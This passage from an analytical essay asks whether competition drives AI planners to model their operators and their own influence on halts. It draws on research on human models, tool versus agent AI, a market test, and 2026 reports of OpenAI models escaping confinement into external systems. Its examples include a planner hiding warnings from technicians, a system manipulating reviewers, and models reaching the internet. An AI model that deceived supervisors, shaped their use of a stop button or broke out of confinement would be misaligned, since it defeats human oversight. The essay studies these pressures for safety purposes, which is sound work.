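Operators can still influence a model whose vocabulary is fixed, whichever program makes the repairs. Suppose the laboratory's model already has a predicate "night". Its engineers supply some night runs as plans that should work and some daytime runs that technicians halted as plans that should fail. Adding "night" as a precondition of starting a run would satisfy every test. The repaired model would then prohibit daytime work, even though nobody had added a predicate for technicians.

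*ExoPredicator* (2025) uses a language model to propose new predicates for a robot's planning model and write them as Python code. A score then determines which to keep, favouring sets of predicates that reduce the computation the planner needs to find plans similar to successful demonstrations. People choose the demonstrations and the score, but they don't have to choose each variable. If the demonstrations showed a robot waiting for a technician's nod, a predicate for the nod could be kept because it made those plans easier to find.

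In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a system for robots, the planning agent itself can make the change. It states what it expects each step of a plan to achieve, then checks the result. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it may revise the plan, gather more information, adjust its beliefs about the simulator's numerical values or edit the simulator's program. A technician halting a robot in a laboratory would create the same kind of mismatch, and an agent that can edit its simulator could reasonably respond by adding halts to it.

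Which variables such a model includes depends partly on how its makers test it. In *PatchWorld* (2026), a language model proposes a program that simulates an environment, a validator looks for failures, and small patches correct them. The paper treats matching the recorded observations and helping an agent make good decisions as related but distinct goals. Testing the match with the records would favour a variable for halts because halts appear there, while testing the agent's decisions would favour the variable only if it improved them, as it did for the laboratory planner that switched to short jobs.

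The list of variables may not reveal this, since a language model could give the name "quiet period" to a predicate that actually predicts that no technician is there. A designer with a record of halts can check by building the model twice, once from all the runs and once without the halted ones, and comparing the plans. If the schedule moves from night to day, halts were influencing it, whatever the variables are called.

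## Whether competition forces the fuller model

A planner can learn from data to account for its operators, even if no one intended it to. Premise 3 concerns designers who deliberately add operators to the model because they compete on results. Some designers leave such things out. The engineers of the Perseverance rover chose not to model their planner's running time because the gain didn't justify the testing, and for years car makers treated other drivers as moving obstacles. But the rover had no commercial rivals, so it is weak evidence about the effects of competition.

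### AI without models of people

The closest debate is about AI systems that learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge safety researchers to work more on AI without "human models", meaning models of people's preferences, approval or thinking. They are concerned with models much richer than a halting rate, such as one that accurately predicts which outcomes people will approve.

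They mainly argue that such a model makes the system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and people review the design before it is built. If the AI models transit but not the reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it also models what reviewers like, the design may be partly suited to getting their approval.

In a hypothetical example, half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns enough about the reviewers that 60% of its bad designs get through, only 60% of the approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

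Leaving people out of the model doesn't fully remove this problem. When reviewers reject designs and engineers revise them, the process still favours systems whose mistakes reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout the system's own search.

They also expect bugs to do less harm. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, a system built to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while one built to satisfy people may try to make them miserable. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate its supervisors.

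Kumar and Garrabrant concede that such systems would be harder to use. People would have to turn each task into a specification that doesn't depend on human judgement, and such specifications usually leave out something people care about. Even a transit network serves passengers, so the task itself contains information about people. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some jobs.

### What a useful system has to know

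Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of this reasoning but thought the drawbacks were decisive. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours a system might choose, so ten bits pick out one behaviour from 1,024. The most useful systems would then be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that did this well would understand people, even without an explicit model of them.

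Developers who avoid human models must therefore accept less useful systems. Shah saw two situations in which this could work. Strong global coordination could stop anyone from building the more useful kind, or one developer could get so far ahead that nobody else mattered. Shah thought such a lead particularly unlikely. Shah had no strong view on coordination but guessed that other people were pessimistic about it.

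The argument is weaker for a planner with a hand-written model, because information about what people want can go into the goal. The chemists at NIST wanted the scheduler to take their older samples from its queue first. A designer could add that preference as a penalty for every hour an old sample waits, without adding a variable for any chemist. Predicting when a technician will halt a run is different, because it requires information about what a person will do. Shah's argument shows that useful planners need a lot of information about what people want, but not that they need information about what people will do.

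When Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question again in 2021, Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding human models. He thought people might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but had little hope of telling whether a system that thought about people was doing so honestly or in order to manipulate them. A ban on all human models would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing them. For a hand-written planner, enforcement starts with reading the list of variables, although a clock can stand in for a technician, as in the example of the laboratory's night shift.

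Shah agreed that some tasks call for more modelling of people than others, and that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Shah also accepted that if people grade only a system's results on a physics problem, the grades contain little information about people, but that the system learns much more about its graders if they also grade how it reached those results. Using numbers made up for illustration, Shah guessed that grading the process as well would multiply the information about people by ten in physics but add only 1% in sales.

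They still disagreed about what to do. Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different risks and that researchers should pursue both. Shah thought the approach that includes human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the other. Shah also expected that developers would have adopted human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, because it is much easier than writing a reward function. This supports premise 3, with convenience as the motive.

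### Tools, agents and services

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the economic case more broadly. A tool AI calculates an answer and leaves people to act on it, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because customers want results rather than advice, and because people slow the process down.

The second point follows from Amdahl's law, which implies that if people take up a share h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose each laboratory job takes 54 minutes of machine time and 6 minutes for a technician's approval. Removing the approval raises output by 11%. If better machines cut their part to 6 minutes, removing the approval doubles output. The incentive to remove the approval therefore grows as the machines get faster.

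Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to learn from and how long to think. There is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings, and an algorithm can do more when it can model and control more of the layers in between. Even a navigation app, which seems to be a pure tool, changes the traffic because so many drivers follow its directions. A route planner that forecasts traffic as if its own advice had no effect will send everyone down the same side street. Its designer can fix that by modeling traffic as a variable the planner can influence.

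*Tools want to become agents* adds that a good plan makes the best use of the AI owner's resources, which include energy, money, social power and the AI itself. A tool asked for the best plan might therefore recommend putting itself to work. It can do this only if its model includes the tool as a resource, so the argument doesn't apply to a thin model.

According to Gwern, an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. A buyer may need convincing that the agent has learned this. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but holds that "the pressure will always be there". One reply is that tools and agents will specialise. Most of the intelligence would come from large models trained to predict fixed data, and agents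 would use those models where action is needed.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that competition requires general agents. Companies can sell the same abilities as separate services, each with a limited task. Competition favours giving AI control of fast decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But slower and more important decisions leave time for people to choose, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. Drexler also expects developers, as they optimise a service, to remove activity that doesn't contribute to its task, because it wastes resources.

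In the laboratory, though, making halts rarer raises output, so the pressure that removes wasteful activity would preserve efforts to make halts rarer. Drexler's services also model people, since they use predictions of what people will approve.

Drexler's remedy is closer to causal confinement. An adviser rewarded for its clients' results gains by steering their decisions, so developers would reward it only for the results given what the client has decided. The model can still include the client's decision, but the adviser doesn't gain by influencing that decision. Drexler admits that competition may work against this, as it does when publishers chase viral news or food companies sell whatever stimulates appetite.

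### A market test

The laboratory's halting example can put a figure on this pressure. Suppose two firms sell planning to laboratories. Firm A fixes the halting rate in its model, so its planner prepares for halts but sees no way to change them, and each laboratory earns 5.00 a day. Firm B's planner models its influence on halts, and each laboratory earns 7.97. If rules, insurers or courts add a cost c to each of B's days, B's advantage is

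7.97 − c − 5.00 = 2.97 − c.

The pressure on A lasts until c reaches 2.97, which is 37% of what B's laboratories earn.

Whether A is tempted or forced to copy B depends on A's costs. Suppose each costs 4 a day to run. A then makes a profit of 1.00 a day and B makes 3.97. If competition cuts the price of laboratory work by a fifth, A's income falls to 4.00 and it only breaks even, while B still makes 2.38. A could survive without copying B if enough customers would pay 25% more for a planner that doesn't try to influence its operators. A hospital might, but a laboratory that competes on price probably wouldn't.

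A one-off validation duty restrains small firms much more than large ones, unless the regulator requires validation at every site. Suppose a regulator requires B to validate its larger model once, for 300. B needs 101 days to earn that back with one laboratory, but just over one day with 100.

Liability depends on whether victims can prove their case and whether the firm can pay. Suppose B's influence on technicians causes serious harm once in 1,000 days, and courts hold B responsible half the time. Damages would have to exceed 5,940, more than two years of one laboratory's earnings, to cancel B's advantage. If B has only 2,000 to lose, its expected cost is at most 1.00 a day, and the pressure on A remains.

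But A can also copy what B's planner does without copying its model. If the useful action is an honest status report, A can send one every morning as a fixed routine and also earn 7.97. B then leads only if its planner finds something better. Suppose it finds the filter that hides warnings from the technician. The filter works as well as the report but reduces earnings by 0.1 instead of 0.2, so B earns 8.07 and leads by 0.10.

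A rule that makes the filter cost B more than 0.10 a day would remove that lead. This threshold is far below 2.97 because the rule only has to make the dishonest method less profitable than the honest one. The rule works only if B deletes the filter from the planner's actions or adds the penalty to its model, since otherwise the rule won't affect what the planner chooses.

The honest method also has to be nearly as good. If the report cut halts only to 8% an hour, A would earn 5.41 and the filter would put B ahead by 2.66. So competition most strongly favours modelling operators when the planner can find ways to influence them that are much more effective than anything a designer would approve in advance.

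Fault-based liability suits this distinction. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to hold AI companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI legislation. Under such a rule, a firm has a good defence if it sends honest reports, but not if it hides warnings. Amodei and Zvi agree that liability isn't enough without regulation. Zvi also worries that a determined company could game a required risk report.

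### What AI companies sold in 2026

Products already on sale are the clearest sign of the pressure. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, and that OpenAI had just extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

An agent that shops for someone has to consider that person's money, and one that writes email has to consider how the recipient might react. The agents can affect both these resources and these people. Companies promote an agent's access to money and email as its main attraction, which supports the first half of premise 3, that designers compete by covering more of what affects results.

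Dots are weaker evidence about operators and off switches. They run on language models, which learn facts about people from their training text, so nobody had to decide to add a variable for either. Their sales also don't show that an agent does better by predicting when its user will stop it.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI also provides the best evidence that a company under competitive pressure will accept expense and delays to confine its models. In July 2026, models it was testing broke out of a restricted computing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Meeting the new security standards caused "great cost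 and delays". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored.

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped its frontier training until 1 October. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow releases, and reports that it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards needed more time.

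These measures are causal confinement, since OpenAI limited what its models could reach but worked to preserve what they could learn about. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company considers internet access useful for teaching models to browse. So, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it built an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents such as Dots can practise. Omitting the web from training would have been simpler and perhaps safer, but it would have made the product worse.

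The confinement is also imperfect. After the July breach, OpenAI kept connections to a few services for purposes such as logging. Its test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the safety benefits would justify that burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI accepted a version of the burden anyway, but it was not entirely alone, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks before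 OpenAI's announcement.

Competition could still reverse the decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) revised OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A clause quoted by AiNews allows OpenAI to "adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is therefore like Firm A in the market test, and has announced in advance that it may copy Firm B.

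The restrictions also loosen once a model leaves training. Employees can then let it use the wider internet, the messaging service Slack and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A model that never left isolation would be useless as a personal agent, so the company confines models mainly where doing so affects customers least.

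### Rules and proof as counter-pressure

OpenAI mostly sets its own standards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which gives an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to be as rigorous about AI.

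Governments had not filled the gap. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help develop technical standards but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Because rivals can ignore such standards, the standards add nothing to c.

Where somebody does demand a safety case, it can favour either a thinner or a fuller model. Each variable added to the planner's model gives reviewers more to check, which favours keeping that model thin. But if a reviewer asks whether the technician can always halt a run, the designer has to represent the technician and the button somewhere, if only in the verifier's model.

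### Mathematics, where the task needs no operator

Formal mathematics is the strongest counterexample to premise 3. A program that searches for a proof starts from axioms, applies permitted steps and stops when it reaches the theorem. Whether a step is valid doesn't depend on who supervises the computer or whether they might turn it off. Adding an operator to the model would not produce a better proof, so a firm that added one would gain nothing over a rival that left it out. A rule outside the model can set how long the program spends on each problem.

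The difficulty is in using the proof. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a task that doesn't depend on people, and ask how anyone would turn success at it into a better future. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant hoped that people could restate some engineering problems, such as how to build a quantum computer, as mathematical questions, but thought this would be very hard. A proof that a laboratory schedule is safe is only as good as its model of the laboratory, and all the pressures that are absent in pure mathematics apply to that model.

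Companies have also developed general models that can contribute to proofs, not only specialised provers. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that OpenAI sells for many kinds of work. In August, OpenAI had put Astra models under its strictest security because they might have critically dangerous cyberattack capabilities. Other proofs in 2026 came from unreleased models, so outsiders know less about how specialised those models were.

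The problem Khanna and colleagues worked on contains no operators, but a general system supplied the ideas. The motive in premise 3 doesn't explain this, since nobody gave Astra knowledge of people in order to find better algorithms. A likelier explanation is that a company can spread the cost of one general model over many uses, so even a customer with a narrow task ends up with a broad system.

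Programs that check formal proofs can stay narrow because they test whether each step follows from the rules and don't need information about where the proof came from. In mathematics, a system that may represent its operators can therefore propose proofs, while a small program that doesn't represent them checks the proofs. In a laboratory, the checker, too, would have to model the stop button.

### ARIA's programme

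The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the same choice between specialised and general systems. David Dalrymple launched its Safeguarded AI programme to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled that part shortly before applications closed because Dalrymple had come to expect that general frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

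Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million intended for specialised AI went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models. The original plan was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an AI's output only once it has been verified. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this "less likely".

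That judgement matters for Shah's argument because if every developer had to use a gatekeeper, no firm could gain by skipping verification, and a cautious designer would be under less pressure to match a less cautious one. The programme has turned to making society more resilient to AI that others release without such checks.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million as of December 2026 and is spending £22 million of it on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" uses, in which software controls physical processes such as power grids, but existing projects continue. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and that its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available had proved false.

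The move to cybersecurity takes the programme towards problems that look more like mathematics. For example, whether a piece of code can write outside its own memory usually doesn't depend on who is supervising it. Ammann describes possible later planning tools for fields such as energy and supply chains, whose recommendations would come with guarantees relative to a formal model, but the programme ends in 2027 and may not get that far.

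If the programme succeeds, it could also weaken one restraint on Firm B, the cost of checking a larger model. Ammann notes that the effort of proving things about a system has tended to scale poorly with its size, and that AI may change this. Suppose B wants to add three yes-or-no variables to its planner's model, for whether the technician is present, whether the switch is reachable and whether an alarm is on. Adding them would multiply the number of possible states by eight. If B's checker examines every state, and the cost of checking rises from 0.5 to 4.0 a day, the extra 3.5 exceeds the 2.97 that B would gain from influencing halts, so B keeps the smaller model. If better tools halve the cost of checking, the extra falls to 1.75, and B profits from adding the operator.
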